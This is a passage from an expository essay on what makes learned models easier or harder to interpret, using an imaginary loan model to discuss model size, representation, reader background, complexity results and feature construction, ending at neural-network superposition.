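# What makes a learned model easier or harder to interpret: size, representation and the reader's background

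## What it means to interpret a model, and how it is measured

A learned model is a procedure that turns inputs into predictions, with details that a computer has fitted to past examples. Interpretability is how well a given person can understand such a model for a given purpose. A bank clerk can apply some learned models with pencil and paper, but others are opaque even to the engineers who trained them. Researchers have mostly tried to explain this difference by the model's size, the variables and form used to express it, and what the reader already knows.

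### One loan model in three forms

Suppose a lender has records of old loans and wants a model that sorts new applicants into "approve" and "refuse". The learning algorithm settles on three facts about each applicant: whether they missed a payment in the past year, whether they earn at least $30,000 a year, and whether their debts come to less than half of a year's income. Input variables like these are the model's features. (The lender and its numbers are imaginary.)

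As a decision tree, the model is a set of questions. Each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict, and the verdicts are the leaves of the tree:

```
Missed a payment in the past year?
├─ yes: refuse
└─ no:  Income at least $30,000?
        ├─ yes: approve
        └─ no:  Debts below half of income?
                ├─ yes: approve
                └─ no:  refuse
```

As a rule list, it is a column of conditions, and the reader stops at the first one that fits:

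1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is at least $30,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, if debts are below half of income, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

As a weighted sum, it gives 2 points for a clean payment record, 1 for sufficient income and 1 for low debts, and the lender approves anyone with 3 points or more.

The three versions agree on all eight possible combinations of answers. For example, an applicant who earns $24,000, owes $6,000 and has missed nothing reaches "approve" through the third question in the tree, and scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 in the points scheme. But the versions make different things easy to see. The tree clearly shows that income makes no difference to someone who has missed a payment. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, call this a feature interaction,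 meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the state of another. In the points scheme, each fact adds the same amount whatever the others are, so the interaction comes only from the cut-off at 3. The reader has to work out that someone who has missed a payment can score at most 2 points.

A neural network would also compute a verdict from the three facts, but it would do so through layers of intermediate sums, with a nonlinear function between one layer and the next and anywhere from dozens to many billions of learned weights. Training does not label these intermediate quantities, so a reader who could see every weight would still have to work out what each quantity represents.

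### The reader and the task

Whether the loan model is interpretable depends on the reader as well as the model, because people differ in what they can inspect and calculate. Researchers have often treated it as a question about the model alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a common procedure in which a researcher declares a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists or linear models with few terms, and then presents an algorithm that optimises within that class. They grant that such choices have some face validity, since the people who make them are human readers too. But models in the same class can differ greatly in size, and a decision tree can have four leaves or four thousand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, on which a model is simulatable only if a person can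 reasonably inspect the whole of it at once and calculate its output. Its experiments limit the depth of decision trees for that reason.

People who interpret a model want different things from it. A refused loan applicant needs one path through the decision tree, and perhaps the easiest way onto another, while someone checking the lender for discrimination needs all the paths. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) point out that the approach that works best for one person may not work best for another. Their examples are a regulator who wants to know why one person was denied a loan, a data scientist debugging a model and a manager making a business decision. People also differ in how much time they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a hospital bedside with the study of a large biological data set, on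 which a scientist may spend hours or days.

Readers also differ in what they know, so the same model can be longer in practice for one reader than for another. An experienced loan officer may read "earns under $30,000 and owes more than half of it" as one thing, an overstretched borrower, while a newcomer has to keep track of two conditions and a fraction. A cognitive chunk is a combination that a reader can hold in mind as one named unit, and Doshi-Velez and Kim expect experience with a task to determine which chunks a reader has. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which concerns neural networks, generalises both points by making the best explanation depend on the concepts its interpreter starts with and what they want to do with it. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) likewise lists relevance to a human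 audience as a separate criterion, alongside the accuracy of the model and the accuracy of the description.

For a given reader and task, which of two models the reader understands better is an empirical question, not a matter of taste.

### Comprehensibility, justifiability and plausibility

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, split interpretability into syntactic, epistemic and pragmatic aspects. The syntactic aspect is whether a reader can grasp the model's content, as they would a textbook definition. The epistemic aspect is how far the model agrees with what the reader already knows about the subject, and the pragmatic aspect is whether it serves the reader's purpose.

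Their example of a gap between the syntactic and the epistemic is a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered days. It is easy to apply, but no one who knows about weather would believe it. A model that predicts tomorrow will be about as warm as today is just as easy to apply and fits experience quite well, but it is unsatisfying as an explanation of the weather, so its pragmatic value is low.

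To each aspect they attach a definition. All three definitions compare two models and none sets a pass mark:

- A model is more *comprehensible* than another, with respect to a task, if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases drawn at random from the task's domain.
- A model is more *justifiable* than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that the reader's prior knowledge imposes.
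- A model is more *plausible* than another if the reader is more likely to accept it.

Swapping the "yes" and "no" branches under the income question in the loan tree would give low earners their loan at once and make high earners pass the test on debts. The altered tree has the same four leaves and should be about as easy to apply, so its comprehensibility hardly changes. But its justifiability drops, because a loan officer expects that earning more never counts against an applicant.

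The difference between justifiable and plausible is subtler. Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate it with learned rules about the quality of life in cities. One rule predicts a high quality of life in cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics, and another predicts it in cities where at least one record was made and there are at least 22 companies or organisations. Both rules are easy to apply and neither contradicts what people know, but readers in an earlier study rated the Olympic rule highly and the rule about records and companies poorly.

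Fürnkranz and colleagues also order the aspects, reasonably saying that a reader has to comprehend a model before checking it against prior knowledge. They add that a model at odds with prior knowledge will not be plausible. That seems too strong, because people sometimes accept a surprising rule that has a good record, and a good deal of learning depends on their doing so. It is also not quite settled where plausibility belongs. They list it once under the epistemic aspect, next to credibility, and once under the pragmatic one. In their crowdsourced experiments on rule length, they explained "plausible" to participants partly as "seeming likely to be true", so the answers probably reflect both whether participants believed a rule and whether it satisfied them.

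### A latent property and its measurable outcomes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from the disorder in the vocabulary. On their view interpretability is a latent property, something that nobody can set or read off directly. An experimenter can manipulate factors thought to influence it, such as the number of features, the visibility of the model's internals or the design of the screen. An experimenter can also measure outcomes that it should affect, such as how well people predict what the model will do. Different factors may push different outcomes in different directions, so a finding always has the form "this factor changed that outcome". The outcomes in use are roughly these:

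| Outcome | What the reader does | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Works out the model's output for a new case | Accuracy, and time per case |
| Counterfactual simulation | Names a change to the case that would alter the output | Accuracy |
| Statement of the rule | Describes in words what the model goes by | Share of correct descriptions |
| Error detection | Notices or corrects a case that the model gets wrong | Errors corrected, or distance from the wrong prediction |
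| Reliance | Makes an estimate with the model's prediction in view | Distance from the prediction, or weight of advice |
| Stated preference | Chooses between two models or explanations | Share of choices, or strength of preference |
| Confidence | Rates their own understanding, or their trust in the prediction | Average rating |
| Automated score | Nothing: there is no human reader | A count such as the number of leaves, or the accuracy of a language model in the reader's place |

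For numerical predictions, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues define simulation error as |*m* − *u*ₘ|, where *m* is the model's prediction and *u*ₘ is the participant's guess at that prediction. Deviation is |*m* − *u*ₐ|, where *u*ₐ is the participant's own estimate of the true value. A small deviation is desirable when the model is right, but when the model is badly wrong, it means the participant missed the mistake. Weight of advice is |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the participant's estimates before and after seeing the prediction. If a clerk would lend $6,000, learns that the model recommends $10,000 and moves to $8,000, the weight is 2,000/4,000, or 0.5.

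Two of these outcomes, simulation and stated preference, can easily rank the same two models in opposite orders. An experienced loan officer might be given twenty new applicants and two models, the loan tree and a cruder one-question model that refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year and approves everyone else. She would almost certainly simulate the one-question model faster and with fewer mistakes. But if asked which model she would accept as an account of who repays, she would probably choose the tree, because the cruder model approves people with no income and heavy debts as long as they haven't missed a payment. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly conjecture that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

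*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 200 people in which several measures disagreed. Participants saw a wavy line with a heatmap over the stretch that supposedly drove an AI's choice between class A and class B. A peak in the stretch that actually determined the choice meant A and a valley meant B, but random peaks and valleys of similar size elsewhere in the line made the relevant one hard to pick out. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's choice in 20 more trials without feedback. The researchers had built the data themselves, so they could make the heatmap cover exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true stretch. That overlap is a version of the correctness score that researchers often use to rate explanation methods without testing them on people.

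Average simulation accuracy in the four groups, from highest heatmap overlap to lowest, was 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Between the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, the automated score fell considerably but simulation accuracy barely changed. Some participants could also simulate the AI without being able to state its rule. Of the 23 people with fully correct heatmaps who got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, only 12 named the peaks and valleys, while nine described some other pattern and two reported none. Self-ratings matched simulation accuracy even less closely. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, where nobody scored above 75%, about 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps.

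Part of the mismatch between self-ratings and accuracy is noise. A shape in a line is hard to put into words, and when nearly everyone is guessing, accuracy varies little except by chance, so self-ratings can't correlate with it much. The mismatch in the group with 85% overlap is harder to explain this way, because accuracy varied widely there and most of the ratings still didn't vary with it.

Some automated scores replace the human reader with a large language model, which sees explanations of another model's behaviour and then predicts that model's outputs. A further weakness of these scores is that the language model can predict well without the explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, chose test cases so that the model under study was right on half of them, which means that a language model that always gave the true answer would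 match it 50% of the time. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, language models scored above 70% on several datasets, and explanations added little.

Researchers had earlier proposed hiding the class names behind neutral labels. When Poché and colleagues did this, an explanation that only revealed which label stood for which class beat every other concept-based method they tried. Their simulators were fairly small models, and one of the four did not show this result, so stronger simulators may behave differently.

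Human readers can take the same shortcut. A loan officer who has never seen the tree will guess "refuse" for an applicant with a missed payment, and be right. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of work on the internals of neural networks, partly corrects for this by defining the utility of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with it minus the probability without it. It applies the same subtraction to the repair of errors. Baer and colleagues instead used a task that nobody could know anything about beforehand. This isolates what people get from the explanation, but leaves out the knowledge that real readers bring.

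### What each kind of evidence can establish

Size and representation are features of the model as presented, so an experimenter can vary them and hold everything else constant. In their experiments on apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed all participants the same apartments and predictions and changed only how the model was presented. When participants are randomly assigned to a version, a difference in simulation accuracy has to come from the presentation. Timed experiments of this design can establish cause and effect for the kind of reader and the task tested.

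The reader's background is harder to study experimentally than a model's size or representation, because researchers can't randomly assign people to spend ten years in lending. If a study compares loan officers with students, any difference in their results could be due to knowledge or to something correlated with it, such as age or motivation. Teaching a few facts to a randomly chosen half of the participants avoids this problem, but it only tests the effect of knowledge that people can learn in one session.

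Proofs about computation can establish how the work of explaining a model of a given form grows with its size, but they don't show what a person finds confusing in a small model. Judgements of plausibility are easy to collect and can cover size, form and reader, but preferring a model doesn't show that someone can use it. Studies of practitioners involve real readers and real tasks, which Doshi-Velez and Kim count as strong evidence that a method works. At work, however, size, form and reader tend to change together, so it is hard to attribute a result to any one of them.

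In tests of how interpretable a neural network is, people usually judge one learned feature at a time. A feature here is a property of the input that the network encodes, not an input variable. These tests can show how legible individual features are under a given representation, but they don't show whether someone who has examined those features understands the network as a whole.

Automated scores are the only evidence that scales to thousands of models. Many are proxy measures, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, used in place of measuring people's understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy or the class of models. Such experiments are scarce, though estimates vary. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers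 on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) tested a method with people. That share is surely too low, because they looked for human studies only in the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation". Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times the 128 that Suh, Hurley and colleagues found.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to check 617 papers from three large machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024 for user studies, and found them in 11%. Pičulin and colleagues judge that most existing user studies are not reproducible and do not discuss their limitations.

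## How model size is counted, and how hard explanations are to compute

Researchers who want to rank models by interpretability without testing readers often count the models' parts. For a decision tree, they count the leaves or measure the depth, which is the largest number of questions on any path. For a rule-based model, they count the rules, the conditions in each rule, or the total conditions. For a weighted sum, they count the terms with non-zero weights, and sometimes the interactions between features. For a neural network, they count the parameters, meaning the learned weights. Description length, the number of bits in the shortest complete statement of the model, applies to models of any form, but it depends on the language used to state the model.

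Ghose and Ravindran note in *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models* (2019) that there is no standard notion of size across model families, or even within one. A boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many trees, can be large because its trees are deep or because it has many of them. People who agree on how to measure size can still disagree about how large an interpretable model can be. Ghose and Ravindran ask whether trees stay interpretable up to a depth of 5 or 10, and in a follow-up, *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle* (2019), they ask whether the limit is 10 or 15.

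The choice of count can also change which model is smaller. A model of two rules with nine conditions each has fewer rules than a model of four rules with two conditions each, but it has more conditions (18 against 8). In *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) found that earlier programs for learning unordered sets of rules often produced very long rules, because they minimised the number of rules first and the number of conditions second. Yu and colleagues minimise the total number of conditions instead.

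### The parity function

The counts can differ enormously even for a single function. The parity of *n* bits is 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. That sentence defines parity for every *n*, but a decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 2ⁿ leaves. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so a path that skipped a bit would give the wrong answer for half of the inputs that followed it. Every path must therefore test all *n* bits, and because each test has two outcomes, the tree has 2ⁿ leaves.

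For ten bits, the sizes are as follows:

| Form | Size |
|---|---|
| English sentence | About a dozen words |
| Decision tree | 1,024 leaves, depth 10 |
| Set of rules for the output 1 | 512 rules, with 10 conditions each |
| Decision diagram (a tree whose branches may rejoin) | 19 questions, depth 10 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 10 hidden units, 121 parameters |
| Sum of products of bits, written as 0 and 1 | 1,023 terms |
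| The same, with bits written as +1 and −1 | 1 term, an interaction of all ten bits |

The tree is shallow enough that some people would accept it as interpretable, but it has far too many leaves. The decision diagram is small because it only has to keep track of whether the count so far is odd or even, which is also how a person would work out parity. A weighted sum of the separate bits with a single cut-off, like the lender's points scheme, can't compute parity. The sentence is short only because English has a word for "odd" and the reader knows it.

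### Working memory

The usual argument for limiting a model's size comes from the psychology of memory. George Miller observed in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) that people can repeat back about seven unrelated items, where an item may be a familiar chunk such as a word. Nelson Cowan put the capacity closer to four chunks in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), for cases where people can't rehearse or group the items.

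Some machine-learning researchers treat figures like these as limits on models. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compares trees with maximum depths of 4 and 20, and objects to the deeper ones partly because their explanations far exceed a "5-9 threshold" for human understanding. The paper cites other work for the threshold, but the range matches Miller's.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because people in memory experiments had to retain items they could no longer see, whereas a loan officer with a printed tree can look at it again. To follow one path, she only needs to remember where she is, whether the path has three questions or fifteen, though fifteen take longer and give her more chances to make a mistake. Memory matters more when she has to combine things that are not side by side on the page, such as when she compares two distant branches or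 keeps a running total over twenty terms, or when she has to recall the model after putting it away.

The memory results support limiting how much a reader has to combine in one step, but not any particular maximum number of leaves. Memory capacity is also measured in chunks, so even a correct limit would mean different numbers of conditions for different readers.

### The work of computing an explanation

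A different approach is to ask how much work a computer has to do to answer questions about a model's predictions. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one class of models more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if answering the question is provably in an easier complexity class. They consider models with *n* yes-or-no features and two possible outputs, and ask three main questions about a model *M* and an input *x*:

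- The *minimum change* is the smallest number of features that have to flip to give an input *y* with *M*(*y*) ≠ *M*(*x*).
- A *minimum sufficient reason* is a smallest set of features such that every input that agrees with *x* on those features gets the same output as *x*.
- *Counting completions* means fixing the values of some features and counting how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a positive output.

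The approved loan applicant has $24,000 of income, $6,000 of debts and no missed payments. Her minimum change is 1, because either a missed payment or higher debts would be enough to get her refused. Her minimum sufficient reason has two features, the clean record and the low debts, because the tree approves her with those two whatever she earns. If only the clean record is fixed, the tree approves three of the four combinations of income and debts.

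Barceló and colleagues work out how hard each question is to answer for decision trees, perceptrons (single weighted sums with a cut-off, like the points scheme) and multilayer networks. They also do this for the simpler task of checking a proposed sufficient reason.

| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a minimum change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
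| Find a minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but every known method of finding one becomes impractically slow in the worst case as the problem grows. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check, but ruling out all counterexamples is hard. A #P-complete problem requires counting solutions, and a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. These distinctions in difficulty all rest on standard but unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP.

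Explanations are never easier to compute for multilayer networks than for trees or perceptrons, which fits the common belief that multilayer networks are harder to interpret. But whether trees or perceptrons are easier depends on the question. In a perceptron, each feature raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount. An algorithm can therefore find a minimum sufficient reason by sorting the features by how strongly they favour the verdict, then taking them from the top until the remaining features can't change it. In the points scheme, the applicant's clean record and low debts are enough to reach the cut-off. A tree has no such ordering, because the effect of one feature depends on the others, so in the worst case the algorithm may have to search through exponentially many sets.

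Counting is easier for trees than for perceptrons or multilayer networks. Each input reaches only one leaf, and a leaf with *m* features left open covers 2ᵐ inputs, so the algorithm only has to add up the counts for the leaves that match the fixed values. For a perceptron, the same task means counting the combinations of weights that reach the cut-off, which is a version of the knapsack problem. An algorithm can still approximate the count efficiently for perceptrons but, under the usual assumptions, not for multilayer networks.

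Even for a single function, the size of an explanation can depend heavily on the question it answers. For parity on *n* bits, the minimum change that flips the output is always one bit, while the minimum sufficient reason always contains all *n* bits.

The complexity classes in the table can't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the problems are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore use a finer theory that treats the permitted number of changes as a small separate quantity. For networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, they show that finding a minimum change is strictly easier with 3*t* + 3 layers than with 9*t* + 27, for every *t* ≥ 1, if another unproven assumption holds. With *t* = 1, this separates 6 layers from 36, but the result doesn't separate 6 from 12.

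All of these results describe the worst case as models grow. A network with three yes-or-no inputs has only eight possible cases, so a person could list its outputs and answer every question in the table. But a computer may quickly find the minimum change in a tree with a million leaves, even though nobody could read the tree. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of how a formal notion correlates with folk wisdom about interpretability, and they don't claim that this notion is the right definition.

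### One prediction and the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) show in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that whether a single prediction is easier to explain than a whole model depends on the model family. They define a global sufficient reason as a set of features whose values determine the output for every possible input, whatever values the other features take.

For perceptrons, as expected, finding a minimum sufficient reason is easier for one prediction (polynomial time) than for the whole model (coNP-complete). The order reverses for decision trees, where the problem is NP-complete for one prediction and solvable in polynomial time for the whole model. Both problems are hard for multilayer networks, but the problem for one prediction is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while the problem for the whole model is only coNP-complete.

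The reversal comes from the number of candidates. One prediction can have exponentially many sufficient reasons from which nothing can be dropped, and the smallest may be hard to find among them. A whole model has exactly one such reason, the set of features that can each change the prediction for at least one input. An algorithm can find this set by starting with all the features and discarding the unneeded ones one at a time, in any order. In a tree, it can quickly check whether a feature is needed by comparing pairs of leaves.

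The check is harder for a perceptron. A feature with a small weight matters only if some combination of the other features leaves the total just short of the cut-off. Looking for that combination is a form of the subset-sum problem, which has no known fast general method.

A whole tree is not necessarily easier for people to understand than one of its predictions. The global sufficient reason of the loan tree is the list "payment record, income, debts". This list shows which features the model uses but not how it uses them, so it would stay the same if the lender swapped the branches under the income question.

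### Depth and the length of an explanation

The approved applicant's path through the loan tree has three conditions, but two of them form a sufficient reason, so the condition on income is redundant. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove that a path can be arbitrarily longer than a sufficient reason for the same prediction, even in the smallest tree that computes a given function. They also found redundant conditions in trees from textbooks and research papers, and in trees that learning algorithms had optimised for size. They conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees should not be called interpretable.

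That conclusion seems too strong, partly because redundant conditions take little computation to remove. Izza and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that trim a path until no condition can be dropped. This is compatible with the NP-completeness result because the trimmed explanation need not be the shortest. A lender could easily print the trimmed reasons next to the path. The conclusion also depends on the task, since someone simulating the tree still has to answer the income question to know which branch to follow.

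Trimmed explanations can still be too long for people to use. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, shorten them further by looking for small sets of features that determine the prediction with high probability rather than with certainty.

In a rule list, too, the full reason for a verdict includes more than the rule that fires. The applicant is approved by the third rule, which has one condition, but that rule applies only because the first two did not. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) therefore counts the conditions in every rule up to and including the one that fires, then adds one for the verdict, so the explanation for her approval has size 4.

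*Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) replaces one large decision tree with a sequence of small ones, tried in order until one gives a positive prediction. The explanation consists only of the path through that tree, and explanations of positive predictions were over 40% shorter than with an ordinary tree. Negative predictions don't get this benefit, because they require a negative result from every small tree.

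Depth can also differ from the number of features a reader has to think about, because a path may test the same feature several times. Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022) define a path's explanation size as the number of distinct features on it in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*. They prove that there is always a tree with the smallest possible worst-case explanation size and a depth of at most 2*d* + log *n*, where *d* is the smallest possible depth and *n* is the number of examples. They also construct data sets on which no tree is close to the best on both measures.

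In practice the trade-off can be mild. Souza and colleagues compared their algorithm with CART, a standard tree learner, on 20 data sets, with a maximum depth of 6 for both. Average accuracy was 82.3% for their algorithm and 82.2% for CART, but the average explanation size was 2.93 features against 3.97. In one pair of equal-sized trees, the most heavily used leaf for one class needed conditions on three features in the CART tree and only one in the other. A researcher who reported just the number of leaves or the maximum depth would miss this difference. Souza and colleagues did not test whether readers would notice it. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) still treats the two goals as separate. It limits the number of decision steps but does not promise minimal explanations.

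### Freitas's objection to size

Alex Freitas, in *Comprehensible Classification Models* (2014), argues against using size as the only criterion of comprehensibility, because even a perfect count of conditions leaves out what they mean. Swapping the income branches of the loan tree, for instance, would make it harder to justify without changing its size. Freitas suggests building readers' expectations into the learning algorithm as monotonicity constraints, for example that a higher income never counts against an applicant. He also warns that users may distrust a very small model because it looks too simple for the problem.

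Size still matters despite his objection. Hardly anyone would rather read a tree of depth 50 than a tree of depth 5 if both used the same features and were equally accurate. But the objection does mean that a small difference in size is poor evidence of which model is easier to interpret when the models also differ in content.

### Whether a simple, accurate model exists

Limiting a model's size would barely reduce its performance if a small model could usually match a large one. Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) that it often can. They observe that on many data sets, quite different learning algorithms perform about equally well. This suggests that the *Rashomon set*, the set of models whose performance is close to the best, is large. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set as a fraction of all the models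 under consideration.

If the set of good models is large enough, it probably contains a simple one. The proof assumes, roughly, that every complex model has a simple one nearby, so a large enough region of good models must include a simple one. When several algorithms reach similar accuracy, it is therefore reasonable to look for a simple model before settling for an opaque one.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) offer a reason why the Rashomon ratio is often large for tabular data in lending, healthcare, education and criminal justice. Outcomes in these fields are noisy, and they show that noisier data lead to larger ratios through the way practitioners train models. For example, whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no application form records, so a complex model can predict repayment only slightly better than a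 simple one.

Even where its assumptions hold, the argument establishes only that a simple model exists. Finding the smallest accurate decision tree is NP-hard, and ordinary learning algorithms take shortcuts. Ghose and Ravindran show the effect of those shortcuts on an artificial data set. The CART algorithm produced a tree of depth 5 with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of about 64%. When they changed only which training examples the algorithm concentrated on, it produced a tree of the same depth that scored about 72%. In *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, guidance from a boosted model that scored 0.84 raised the score of a depth-5 tree from 0.63 to 0.77. Better training therefore recovered some of the accuracy that small trees seemed to lose, but the guided tree still scored below the boosted model.

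The argument is also much weaker for data with little noise and a complicated pattern. Among the 20 data sets of Souza and colleagues, trees of depth 6 or less identified only 45% to 48% of printed letters. On poker hands they reached 53% to 55%, but always answering "nothing" would score about 50%, because about half of all hands contain nothing of value. Poker labels have no noise, because the five cards determine the hand. The rule for a pair, two cards of the same rank, is also as short as the rule for parity. A tree that tests the rank of one card at a time must be very large to express that rule, whereas a tree with "number of matching ranks" as a feature could express it with a single test.

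## How the choice of variables changes what there is to read

A model's size depends heavily on the variables it can use. Suppose points are scattered evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and a model has to pick out those whose horizontal coordinate *x*₁ is greater than their vertical coordinate *x*₂. The boundary between the two classes is the diagonal *x*₁ = *x*₂.

### A diagonal boundary

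A decision tree that tests one coordinate at a time can only cut vertically and horizontally, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. It can divide the square into *k* vertical strips of equal width and cut each strip horizontally at the midpoint of the diagonal's segment in that strip. Each strip then has one leaf above the cut and one below, which makes 2*k* leaves in total. The tree misclassifies two small triangles in each strip, each with an area of 1/(8*k*²), so its total error is 1/(4*k*).

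| Strips | Leaves | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 5% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.1% |

No other arrangement of the cuts gives a lower error with the same number of leaves. Every leaf is a rectangle. If the diagonal crosses a leaf over a horizontal distance *d*, the leaf contains a square of side *d* that the diagonal cuts in half, so the leaf misclassifies an area of at least *d*²/2 whichever class it predicts. These distances add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. A tree with *L* leaves therefore has an error of at least 1/(2*L*), which the strips achieve.

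If the tree can use the variable *x*₁ − *x*₂, it needs only one question, whether the difference is above zero, and makes no errors. The loan tree already uses a variable of this kind in its third question, which compares debts with half of income. A tree that could only test debts and income separately would need a staircase of questions there too.

The questions in an oblique decision tree test weighted sums of variables. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* (Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, 1994) compares its oblique algorithm with a version restricted to one variable per question. On images of faint stars and galaxies, the oblique trees averaged 13 leaves and 95.0% accuracy, while the restricted trees averaged 29 leaves and 94.0%. On diabetes records, the oblique trees averaged 5.4 leaves and the restricted trees 11.4, with similar accuracy. On iris measurements, however, both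 versions had about three leaves.

Counting leaves makes the oblique trees look simpler than they are, though. Murthy and colleagues note that an oblique tree with fewer leaves may contain more information, because each question is more complicated. The star and galaxy data had 14 measurements per image. A tree with 13 leaves has 12 questions, and if each used all 14 measurements, the reader would have 168 weights and 12 cut-offs to read. Each of the restricted tree's 28 questions uses only one measurement and one cut-off.

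Researchers disagree about how much oblique questions reduce interpretability. *CART-ELC* (2025) describes oblique trees as "still being fairly interpretable" and cites Murthy and colleagues, whose experiments measured accuracy and the number of leaves rather than readers' understanding. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) warns that oblique questions can be less interpretable, especially when they combine many variables. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) compromises by allowing at most two variables per question, so that a reader can see each boundary drawn on a page.

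The number of leaves means very little unless new variables are restricted. The lender could define a variable called "creditworthy" that equals the output of the whole loan tree, and then publish a tree with one question. That tree would be no easier to understand, because the reader would still have to learn what "creditworthy" stood for.

### When a new variable is understandable

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that models are only as interpretable as their input variables. They split the interpretability of a variable into several properties, of which these matter most here:

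- A variable is *readable* if its name uses words or codes the reader knows, which rules out "x12".
- It is *understandable* if it refers to a real-world quantity the reader can reason about. Age qualifies, but the logarithm of humidity may not.
- It is *meaningful* if the reader has reason to think it bears on the outcome.
- It is *simulatable* if the reader could recompute it from the raw data. "Test grade over time" fails, because it could be the slope of a trend line or the difference between two grades.

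A variable can have some of these properties without the others. "Income minus debts" has all four for a loan officer. "Income minus age" is readable and anyone can compute it, but it doesn't measure anything. In a model that Zytek and colleagues explained to child welfare workers, missing dates of birth for both parents lowered the predicted risk to a child. One expert understood the variable but could not imagine why it would lower the risk.

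Programs that construct variables automatically often select them for predictive power alone. *Discovery of Fatigue Strength Models via Feature Engineering* (2025), a study of welded steel, used a program that subtracts or divides every pair of variables, fits a small tree to each result and keeps the best predictors. It can produce candidates such as a steel's strength minus the thickness of a plate. The researchers inspected the selected variables afterwards. *The autofeat Python Library for Automated Feature Engineering and Selection* (2019) describes a program that can check units in advance, so that it never subtracts a temperature from a volume. This check is sensible but weak, since it still allows an applicant's income minus the price of their car. Many candidates can also remain, because three original variables can grow into more than 4,000 candidates in three steps.

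People can also construct variables by summarising others. Designers of online courses combine hours of video watched and homework attempts into "participation", which is much quicker to read than the original variables but harder to check. Doctors who worked with Zytek and colleagues found some averages less interpretable than the original signals, such as a patient's pulse over time. A summary helps readers who trust it and don't need the details, but surgeons often need them.

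The list of properties comes from its authors' experience in five fields, not from experiments. They reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found only one that had directly measured with users how interpretable the variables were.

### Superposition

A neural network constructs its own, unlabelled variables during training, and its last step is often just a weighted sum of them. Researchers can sometimes label these variables by checking which inputs activate each neuron, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

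*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. For each input, a layer of the network produces one number per neuron, called an activation. Together, these numbers define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The paper assumes that the network represents each feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction in this space. In superposition, the network stores more features than the space has dimensions.

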